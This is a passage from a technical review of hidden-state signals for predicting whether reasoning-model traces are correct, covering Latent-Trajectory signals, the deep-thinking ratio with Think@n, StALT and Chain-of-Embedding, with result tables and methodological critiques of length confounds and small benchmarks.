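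| Model | Signal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | Route finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Net | 0.688 | 0.757 | 0.641 |
| | Cumulative | 0.690 | 0.697 | 0.687 |
| | Aligned | 0.670 | 0.755 | 0.662 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Net | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.625 |
| | Cumulative | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.785 |
| | Aligned | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-14B | Net | 0.671 | 0.921 | 0.637 |
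| | Cumulative | 0.655 | 0.947 | 0.748 |
| | Aligned | 0.635 | 0.909 | 0.679 |

All 27 values are above 0.6, so both the formulas and their directions carried over between these models. But Vilas and colleagues also tested a measure of how much the hidden state changes from one layer to the next, adapted from an earlier method called Chain-of-Embedding. On AIME, its direction reversed between models, with an AUROC of 0.795 for the DeepSeek model and 0.295 for Qwen3-14B.

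The values above 0.9 all come from one model on 30 problems. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has identical values for Net Change and Aligned Change on two benchmarks, which may be a copying error. The three models are also similar in size, and none learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning.

The AUROCs are pooled over all problems, so a signal could score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Most positive results on internal signals lack a control for this, according to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026).

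### The comparison with confidence

Vilas and colleagues report much lower AUROCs for confidence scores: 0.59 for logit margin (the gap between the two highest logits), 0.49 for perplexity and 0.44 for entropy. But they computed these scores at a single token, by adding "Final Answer:" after the trace ended and looking at the model's probabilities for the next token. DeepConf and self-certainty average over thousands of tokens, so the study doesn't show that hidden-state movement predicts correctness better than those methods do.

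Entropy also needs its sign reversed, because high entropy means low confidence. Reversing it, as the researchers did for Cumulative Change, raises its average AUROC from 0.44 to 0.56, which is still well below the averages for the Latent-Trajectory signals. But for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA Diamond, the reversal raises entropy's AUROC from 0.230 to 0.770, higher than any of the three Latent-Trajectory signals.

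Confidence at the answer token was less consistent across models. On GPQA Diamond, high perplexity was associated with incorrect answers for Qwen3-14B (AUROC 0.272) but with correct ones for the DeepSeek model (0.656). A user would have to learn separately for each model whether high perplexity signals a correct or an incorrect answer.

### Accepting an answer before all five traces are written

To use a signal for answer selection, Vilas and colleagues generated up to five traces, one at a time, and accepted the first whose score passed a threshold. If none passed, they took a majority vote.

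They set a separate threshold for each signal, model and benchmark, using problems with known answers. Each of three random splits used 30% of the problems for calibration and the rest for testing. The candidate thresholds were the 20th to 99th percentiles of the signal among incorrect calibration examples. They simulated the whole procedure with each candidate and used the median of the best two. When there were fewer than 15 incorrect examples, they used the median of the signal instead. On AIME, each calibration set had only nine problems, or 45 traces. At an accuracy of 70 to 80%, only about 9 to 14 of those traces would be wrong.

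They also tested a weighted sum of the three signals, with weights based on how strongly each one correlated with correctness on 10% of the data. The table shows accuracy in percent for the majority vote, for always choosing the shortest of the five traces, and for the lowest and highest of the four Latent-Trajectory scores:

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Shortest trace | Latent-Trajectory scores |
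|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GPQA Diamond | 59.9 | 60.9 | 61.1 to 62.1 |
| DeepSeek, AIME 2025 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 58.7 to 61.9 |
| DeepSeek, route finding | 27.5 | 28.8 | 28.6 to 30.9 |
| Phi-4, GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 69.2 | 68.8 to 69.6 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 79.4 to 82.6 |
| Phi-4, route finding | 41.3 | 38.8 | 42.3 to 44.4 |
| Qwen3, GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 64.5 | 63.3 to 64.2 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 79.4 to 84.1 |
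| Qwen3, route finding | 36.3 | 30.6 | 35.4 to 37.8 |

Vilas and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2.6 percentage points over majority voting, with individual results from −1.4 to +14.1. Token use fell by 48% on average and by up to 70%. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they kept the 70% figure but replaced the 2.6-point gain with a general statement that accuracy held up or improved on average.

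About half of the total gain comes from Qwen3-14B on AIME. Without that combination, the average gain is about 1.3 points. Choosing the shortest trace also gained 10 points for Qwen3-14B on AIME, so the signals may have added little beyond length there.

Another weakness of the AIME comparison is that it uses different sets of problems. The majority-vote accuracies correspond to 17, 24 and 21 correct answers out of 30, so they cover the full benchmark, while the results for the signals are averages over test sets of 21 problems. Part of the difference could therefore depend on which problems were in the test sets.

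The savings are easier to believe, but they should be compared with those from always taking the first trace. For the DeepSeek model on the route-finding task, Net Change accepted a trace early on 99.4% of problems and used only 1.43 traces per problem. Always taking the first trace would use 80% fewer tokens than five traces of equal length. Vilas and colleagues do not report how accurate that would be, so we can't tell how much the threshold adds.

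Accepted traces were often much more accurate than average. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA Diamond, Aligned Change accepted a trace on 44.6% of the problems, and 88.1% of those answers were correct. Yet accuracy over all problems was 69.6%, slightly below the 70.2% from majority voting. This suggests that the signal mostly identified problems that majority voting would also have answered correctly. It still saves computation, since those problems need fewer traces.

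### Choosing a trace after 2,000 tokens

The researchers also tested the signals on unfinished traces by recomputing Net Change and Cumulative Change every 500 tokens, treating the latest segment as the last. They left out Aligned Change because it compares every update with the final state, which isn't known yet. AUROC rose above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens and generally kept rising. Net Change was the better early predictor on GPQA Diamond and AIME, and Cumulative Change was better on route finding.

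For early selection, the model started five traces in parallel and paused each at 2,000 tokens. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then used the signals to choose one trace to finish. If a full trace takes 12,000 tokens, this method uses 20,000 tokens (12,000 for the chosen trace and 2,000 for each of the other four), compared with 60,000 for five full traces.

The measured savings ranged from 49% to 72%. Compared with a five-trace majority vote, accuracy changed by −1.3 to +6.7 points and was higher in seven of the nine combinations. On AIME, the gains were two problems for the DeepSeek model and one for each of the other two models. Unlike the signals themselves, the random forest must be trained on traces with known outcomes.

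*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) also found early signals, using a logistic regression trained on the geometry of hidden-state paths. From the first 20% of each response, it predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With the whole response, the AUROCs were only 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90. The test used three responses to each of 86 questions, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong, so the classifier may have learned more about the questions than about the individual responses.

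### Length may explain part of the result

A longer trace has more segments, and every extra segment adds to Cumulative Change. Incorrect traces are often longer than correct ones, so Cumulative Change could predict correctness even if the hidden states moved in the same way in both.

Vilas and colleagues divide Net Change by the number of segments to control for length, but this can overcorrect. Suppose that every update has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, which is roughly how random steps behave in a space with thousands of dimensions. The drift then grows with the square root of the number of updates:

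| | 10 segments | 37 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the drift vector | 3 | 6 |
| Net Change | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Cumulative Change | 9 | 36 |
| Aligned Change | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The longer trace looks worse on all three signals, although both traces consist of the same kind of random steps. The example also shows a problem with the researchers' interpretation that correct traces move farther overall, because Net Change measures drift per segment. A short trace can therefore have a higher Net Change than a long one that ends farther from its start.

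Traces cut off by the token limit could strengthen the link between high Cumulative Change and incorrect answers. The models had to stop after 31,768 tokens, or about 64 segments. A trace that reached this limit before giving an answer would count as incorrect and would also tend to have a very high Cumulative Change.

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Vilas and colleagues address length only through the division in Net Change and the comparison with the shortest trace, and they do not report an AUROC for length itself. Choosing the shortest trace reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4 points compared with majority voting, which they take as evidence that length alone is unreliable. But this baseline always picks a single trace, whereas the signal-based methods can fall back on a vote. A fairer test would give trace length its own calibrated threshold and the same fallback.

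The results on unfinished traces are better evidence that the signals reflect more than trace length. At 4,000 tokens, every trace still running has eight segments, so differences in Cumulative Change can't come from the number of segments. An AUROC above 0.6 at that point suggests that movement itself carries some information about correctness. The averages for complete traces are higher, at 0.71 to 0.74, and the difference could come from length, information that appears later, or both.

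Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, showed how much correcting for length can change such results. They used every tenth token, instead of 500-token averages, to measure directness, which is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path. They then regressed directness on the logarithm of trace length and kept only the part that length did not explain.

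On competitive programming problems, correcting for trace length changed the median correlation between directness and difficulty across six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems had seemed to produce less direct paths only because their traces were longer. The corrected correlations were +0.05 for mathematics and +0.26 for logic puzzles.

Gjølbye and colleagues studied difficulty rather than correctness, so their results don't show that Aligned Change would also reverse. But they recommend reporting the statistics both with and without a length correction when comparing correct and incorrect solutions. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) likewise found that token count was a competitive predictor of correctness. They criticize Latent-Trajectory signals for averaging all layers equally.

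### Latent Velocity Entropy

*Beyond Logits* (ICML 2026) introduces Latent Velocity Entropy, a score based on whether the movement of hidden states is spread evenly or comes in a few large jumps. The total length of the path doesn't show this difference. The paper's premise is that changes in the hidden states are often more concentrated in successful reasoning than in unsuccessful reasoning.

A simplified version of the idea applies the entropy formula to movement instead of token probabilities. If $m_t$ is the size of the change at step $t$, then each step has a share $q_t$ of the total, and the entropy of the shares is

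$$H = -\sum_t q_t\log q_t, \qquad q_t = \frac{m_t}{\sum_s m_s}$$

Four changes of size 1 have an entropy of 1.39. Changes of 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 also add up to 4, so Cumulative Change would be the same, but their entropy is only 0.59. The highest possible entropy is the logarithm of the number of steps, so this simple version would tend to be higher for longer traces.

Latent Velocity Entropy requires no training. Across four reasoning benchmarks, it remained useful where confidence-based scores failed, and worked especially well on mathematics. On MATH-500, a normalized variant nearly matched the accuracy of majority voting while using far fewer samples.

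## Deep-thinking ratio: how late in the network each token is settled

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, follow each token through the model's layers, whereas Latent-Trajectory signals follow hidden states along the text. They call a token a deep-thinking token if the model's prediction keeps changing until the last layers, rather than getting close to its final form after a few. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of these tokens in a trace, and they expect it to be higher in traces that reach the right answer.

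### Reading a prediction from the middle of the network

The prediction head multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a large matrix, the output matrix $W_U$, to get the logits. A researcher can apply the same matrix to the hidden state of any earlier layer:

$$p_{t,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_{t,l})$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the hidden state for token $t$ after layer $l$. The result approximates what the model would predict if its computation stopped at that layer. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B. The expected next token, C, may enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the final layer.

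The output matrix is suited to the last layer, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a different format. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens mostly produced rare tokens from early layers, while the Tuned Lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, mostly produced common ones. So a token that appears to settle late may have settled earlier in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

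### From divergence to a ratio

To measure how far a layer's prediction is from the final one, Chen and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is the entropy of the average of the two distributions, minus the average of their entropies:

$$D_{t,l} = H\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$$

$L$ is the last layer. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Suppose the final layer gives four tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. A middle layer that puts 0.97 on the second token and 0.01 on each of the others has a divergence of 0.90. A middle layer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 already favors the first token, and its divergence is 0.17.

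The rest of the calculation has three steps:

1. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is at or below a threshold $g$, set to 0.5.
2. The deep zone starts at layer $\lceil \rho L \rceil$, where the depth fraction $\rho$ is 0.85.
3. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens with a settling depth in the deep zone.

gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers. Since 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, its deep zone starts at layer 31. If five tokens settle at layers 4, 12, 33, 31 and 20, two of them are in the deep zone and the ratio is 2/5.

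The threshold is fairly lenient. When the final layer is almost certain of a token, the token counts as settled once an earlier layer gives it a probability of only about 0.29. It still counts if later layers move away from it, so a prediction that comes close to the final one at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 34 has a settling depth of 10.

In one response from gpt-oss-120b, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer, 13, tended to settle earlier after its first appearance. The ratio therefore probably depends partly on how much of a trace is calculation and how much is connecting prose or repetition.

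### Correlations over five points

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They sampled 25 responses to each question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA Diamond. For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, they sorted the responses by score into five equal bins and correlated the score with each bin's average accuracy.

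The mean correlation was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio, 0.605 for self-certainty and 0.594 for shortness, which is trace length with its sign reversed. Negative entropy averaged 0.571 and log-probability 0.527.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well a score separates individual traces, because averaging within bins removes nearly all the variation that makes traces hard to tell apart. Suppose accuracy in five evenly spaced bins, from lowest to highest, is 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74%. The correlation across bins is 1, but across individual traces the correlation between bin number and correctness is only about 0.03, and the AUROC is about 0.52.

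A correlation over five points is also unstable. If score and accuracy were unrelated, the correlation would still be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time. The results are averages over 30 random seeds, which reduces the sampling noise, but each competition still has only 30 problems.

Two of their baselines show how fragile the measure is. Log-probability and negative perplexity put traces in the same order, so they produce the same five bins with the same accuracies. Yet the mean correlation is 0.527 for log-probability and 0.219 for negative perplexity. For gpt-oss-20b at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlations are +0.616 and −0.677. Unless the researchers used different samples for the two scores, the scores differ only in how far apart they place the bins on the score axis.

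The correlation also depends on the choice of divergence. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort on AIME 2025, replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Kullback-Leibler divergence changed it from 0.869 to −0.698. Chen and colleagues also compared values of $g$ and $\rho$ on one of the 32 combinations in the main results, gpt-oss-20b at high effort on GPQA Diamond. The slope stayed positive for every depth fraction from 0.8 to 0.95, but a threshold of 0.25 gave a flatter trend. Under their definition, a lower depth fraction enlarges the deep zone, so it can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged, although they write that it reduces the ratio.

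Correlations calculated without bins are much smaller. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the Tuned Lens to find the layer at which the answer to a multiple-choice question settled in five non-reasoning models. Later settling was correlated with *wrong* answers in 81 of 85 model-dataset combinations, though most of the correlations were below 0.3. Chen and colleagues report the opposite direction, but the two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured only the token for the answer letter. Late settling at that token may indicate uncertainty about the answer, while many late-settling tokens across a long trace may indicate more calculation.

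### Does the direction hold on every model?

The table shows the correlation between the deep-thinking ratio and accuracy for each variant, with the mean for shortness in the last column:

| Model variant | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Mean | Mean for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 0.840 | 0.930 | 0.305 | 0.976 | 0.76 | −0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.795 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
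| gpt-oss-120b, high | 0.905 | 0.796 | 0.972 | 0.845 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 0.730 | 0.373 | 0.689 | 0.935 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | −0.192 | 0.161 | 0.247 | 0.718 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.824 | 0.610 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.430 | 0.974 | 0.902 | 0.885 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | −0.657 | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.828 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

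The ratio correlates with accuracy in the expected direction in 30 of the 32 cases. The correlation between log-probability and accuracy is less consistent and depends more on the model. It is positive in 23 of 24 cases on the gpt-oss models. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, it is strongly positive on AIME 2025 and HMMT but close to zero on AIME 2024 (−0.037) and GPQA Diamond (0.068). On Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it is positive on GPQA Diamond (0.589) but strongly negative on AIME 2024 (−0.857) and HMMT (−0.803), where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

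The ratio also changes direction on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from −0.657 on AIME 2024 to 0.855 on AIME 2025. The model is the same, so differences in training can't explain the change, which must come from the problems or from chance. The direction found on one set of 30 problems may therefore not hold on the next, even when both sets come from the same competition.

Three quarters of the 32 combinations come from the two gpt-oss models, so the overall mean mostly describes that family. It also understates the correlation between shortness and accuracy for most models. Longer traces were more accurate in only three combinations, all from gpt-oss-120b at low effort. Without that variant, the mean correlation is 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the ratio.

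The ratio's denominator is the trace's length, so a longer trace can have more deep-thinking tokens and still have a lower ratio. Chen and colleagues show two attempts by gpt-oss-120b at the same AIME problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, and the incorrect one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The incorrect trace therefore has about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times the roughly 710 in the correct one. Chen and colleagues do not report how well the ratio predicts accuracy among traces of similar length.

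### Higher effort, lower ratio

Chen and colleagues also compared the three effort settings of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Higher effort raised accuracy but lowered the deep-thinking ratio.

At a given effort level, traces with higher ratios tend to be more accurate, but the effort level with the highest ratios is the least accurate. Someone who pooled low- and high-effort traces and chose those with the highest ratios would tend to pick low-effort ones.

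The researchers attribute the lower ratio at higher effort to a shift in computation from depth to length. The model, they argue, writes more tokens, each of which needs less revision in the late layers, and total computation still rises. They add that a longer trace has a larger denominator, but this lowers the ratio only if the extra tokens settle late less often than the others. That may happen because high-effort traces contain more checking and restating of earlier results. Repeated numbers settle early, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

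They conclude that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) found that 33% of tokens settle in the top quarter of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 85% in gpt-oss-20b. Hu's definition of settling is stricter, because the most likely token has to match the final one and stay the same through all later layers. The texts came from only nine prompts, and some were very repetitive, so the exact percentages may not apply to reasoning traces. Still, a cutoff chosen on one of these models would be of little use on the other.

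*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) warns more generally that this ratio alone can underestimate the structure of a model's reasoning.

### Think@n: keeping half the traces after 50 tokens

Think@n uses the ratio to save computation. It generates the first 50 tokens of 48 traces for a problem, computes the ratio on those tokens and stops the 24 traces with the lowest ratios. The other 24 run to the end, and their majority vote is the answer. Think@n compares only traces for the same problem in the same mode, so differences in the ratio's typical level between models or effort settings don't affect which traces it keeps.

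Chen and colleagues tested Think@n on gpt-oss-120b at medium effort and on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is smaller than the Qwen model in their correlation tests. They also ran the same procedure with self-certainty in place of the ratio. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column gives thousands of tokens per problem for the full vote and for Think@n.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote of 48 | Top half by self-certainty | Think@n | Tokens (thousands) |
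|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 235 → 121 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 308 → 155 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 356 → 182 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 94 → 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 950 → 482 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 1,073 → 538 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 1,276 → 641 |
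| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 411 → 207 |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote in all eight cases, by 1.5 points on average, while using about half the tokens. It beat selection by self-certainty in seven of the eight. The weak results for self-certainty are consistent with the DeepConf study, where filtering by confidence in the first tenth of a trace lowered accuracy.

Any rule that stops half the traces after 50 tokens would save almost the same amount, even if it chose them at random. Voting over 24 randomly chosen traces may also be nearly as accurate as voting over all 48. Chen and colleagues do not report this random baseline, which would show what the ratio adds.

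The accuracy gains are also within the uncertainty of the baseline. For the 48-trace majority vote of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, one of the paper's tables gives 92.7% and another gives 90.0%, with identical token counts. This 2.7-point gap is larger than Think@n's 2.0-point advantage in the table above, and both are less than one problem on a 30-problem benchmark.

### What 50 tokens can reveal

Chen and colleagues chose the 50-token prefix after comparing several lengths on AIME 2025, which is also one of the benchmarks in the main results:

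| Tokens used for the ratio | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 92.0 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 92.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 92.7 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.0 | 1.3 |
| Whole trace | 94.0 | 0.3 |

If the ratio measured reasoning quality, computing it over 2,000 tokens should be at least as informative as computing it over 50. The table shows no such trend, and the high value at 50 may be due to chance.

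A ratio based on 50 tokens is very noisy. If each token had an independent 16% chance of settling late, the ratio would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. That is as large as the difference between the correct and incorrect traces in the AIME example.

Length does not explain the gain from short prefixes. The token totals imply that the gpt-oss-120b traces Think@n kept on AIME 2025 averaged about 6,420 tokens, compared with 6,410 for all 48. Problem difficulty can't explain it either, because the method chooses among traces for the same problem.

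Other studies have found only weak signals this early. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* reports within-problem AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.56 for hidden-state probes from token 32 onwards. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested how well probes could predict whether a model's reasoning would converge. At 50 tokens, the probes' AUROC was 0.074 higher than that of baselines that did not use hidden states. At 150 tokens, the best layer's AUROC was still only 0.608.

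Signals predict correctness better when they can use more of the trace. *ReasonOps* (2026) predicts correctness from the sequence of reasoning operations in the text, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.605 after 10% of the trace and 0.701 at the end. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, 10% of an average trace is about 640 tokens, so 50 tokens are less than 1%.

The start of a trace can still matter. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first reasoning step points to a wrong answer, the final answer is usually wrong too. But the first 50 tokens are often too few to include that step. In the two AIME attempts that Chen and colleagues print, gpt-oss-120b used roughly its first 50 tokens to restate where the problem's two circles are.

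## StALT: one model family with thinking off and on

The deep-thinking ratio compares layers within one token, and Latent-Trajectory signals compare stretches of 500 tokens. Furuya and Tanimura compare both layers and individual tokens. Their score, StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), measures how much the hidden states change from one token to the next, with most weight on the layers where the current token's hidden state changes most. They expect correct traces to score higher. They also measured StALT in Qwen3-4B with thinking off and on.

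### From two kinds of change to one score

Let $h_t^l$ be the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. StALT uses two distances, one between neighbouring tokens at the same layer and one between neighbouring layers at the same token:

$$a_{t,l} = \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\rVert, \qquad b_{t,l} = \lVert h_t^l - h_t^{l-1}\rVert$$

A softmax turns the changes between layers into weights. StALT is the weighted change between tokens, averaged over a trace of $T$ tokens:

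$$w_{t,l} = \frac{e^{b_{t,l}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_{t,k}/\tau}}, \qquad \text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{l} w_{t,l}\,a_{t,l}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 by default. For example, if a token in a two-layer model has layer changes of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If its changes from the previous token are 3 and 1, it contributes 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76, whereas a plain average would give 2.

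With layer changes of 20 and 0, the first layer would get almost all the weight. Something similar seems to happen in real models. On MATH-500, using only the layer with the largest change gives almost the same AUROC as the full formula for all five reasoning models tested. Weighting all layers equally lowers the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.74 to 0.67. On GPQA Diamond, equal weighting lowers the AUROC for gpt-oss-20b from 0.60 to 0.42, which reverses the signal's direction.

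StALT is a per-token average, so unlike Cumulative Change, it does not automatically increase with trace length. But like Cumulative Change, it is a distance, so a threshold from one model would mean little on another.

### Strong on Qwen3, weaker elsewhere

Furuya and Tanimura designed the score after comparing Qwen3-0.6B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning traces. In Qwen, changes between tokens were larger in correct traces than in incorrect ones, mainly near the end of the trace and across many of the higher layers. Changes between layers also differed, but only at a few depths. In Llama, neither kind of change differed much between correct and incorrect traces.

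They then tested StALT on five reasoning models with thinking on and two models without long reasoning. Each cell below gives the AUROC of StALT, then the AUROC of ranking traces by length, shortest first. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, non-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
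| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (no long reasoning) | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.51 |
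| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (no long reasoning) | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.69 |

On the Qwen3 models, StALT does about as well as length, with an average lead of 0.015. On SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, length is better in all ten comparisons, by about 0.09 on average. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the pattern extends beyond Qwen3, but gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence for this. Its AUROC on the STEM questions is 0.53, slightly below the Llama model's. The three Qwen3 models also aren't independent tests, because all were distilled from the same flagship models.

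To check whether StALT merely reflects length, the researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces by length and computed StALT's AUROC within each group. StALT still predicted correctness, so it contains some information that length does not. However, the groups were coarse, and the check pooled all problems and covered only one model on one benchmark.

StALT gets most of its information about correctness from the thinking part of the response. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, its AUROC is 0.78 on the thinking tokens alone and 0.63 on the final answer text. The first quarter of the response gives 0.69, but using this to stop traces early would require knowing the full length of the response in advance.

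StALT is weaker on questions that depend more on knowledge. For the Qwen3 models, its AUROC falls from 0.77–0.80 on STEM subjects to 0.68–0.70 on subjects such as history, law and economics. The researchers take this as a sign that StALT tracks reasoning more than recall. But length also predicts correctness less well on the non-STEM questions, so the drop may have a simpler cause. Token entropy with its sign reversed, a plain confidence score, does better on the non-STEM questions than on the STEM ones. Its AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.66 to 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, slightly above StALT's for both models.

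### Chain-of-Embedding and its reversal

The same evaluation includes an older hidden-state score, Chain-of-Embedding, which ignores the order of the tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all tokens in a response at each layer. This gives one point per layer, and the points form a path from the input embedding, $h_0$, to the last layer, $h_L$. Let $M_l$ be the distance from one point to the next, and $A_l$ the angle between them as seen from the origin. The first version of the score, CoE-R, compares both with the direct change from start to end:

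$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M_{\text{direct}}} - \frac{A_l}{A_{\text{direct}}}\right)$$

Suppose a two-step path starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 1). If it passes through (0.5, 0.5), each step covers half the direct distance and half the direct angle, so CoE-R is 0. If it passes through (3, 3) instead, the angles are the same but each step is 2.55 times the direct distance, so CoE-R is 2.05. CoE-R is therefore high when a path makes a long detour without turning much.

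The second version, CoE-C, treats each change as a vector with length $M_l$ and angle $A_l$. It averages the vectors and takes the length of the average, which makes it less sensitive to a single extreme value.

Wang and colleagues expected correct answers to have higher scores because Qwen2-7B-Instruct made longer detours on questions it answered correctly. Across seven models without long reasoning, the average AUROC on mathematics was 0.69 for CoE-R and 0.75 for CoE-C, compared with 0.66 for entropy. Qwen1.5-7B was an exception. Its correct answers tended to have higher CoE-C scores than its incorrect ones (AUROC 0.77) but lower CoE-R scores (AUROC 0.38).

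In Furuya and Tanimura's evaluation, CoE-R often points the wrong way:

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, non-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
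| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

On MATH-500, reversing the score's sign would raise the result for Qwen3-8B from 0.29 to 0.71, close to StALT's 0.74, but would lower the result for SmolLM3-3B from 0.72 to 0.28. Choosing one sign per model isn't enough for gpt-oss-20b, because a high score goes with incorrect answers on STEM questions and with correct answers on the rest.

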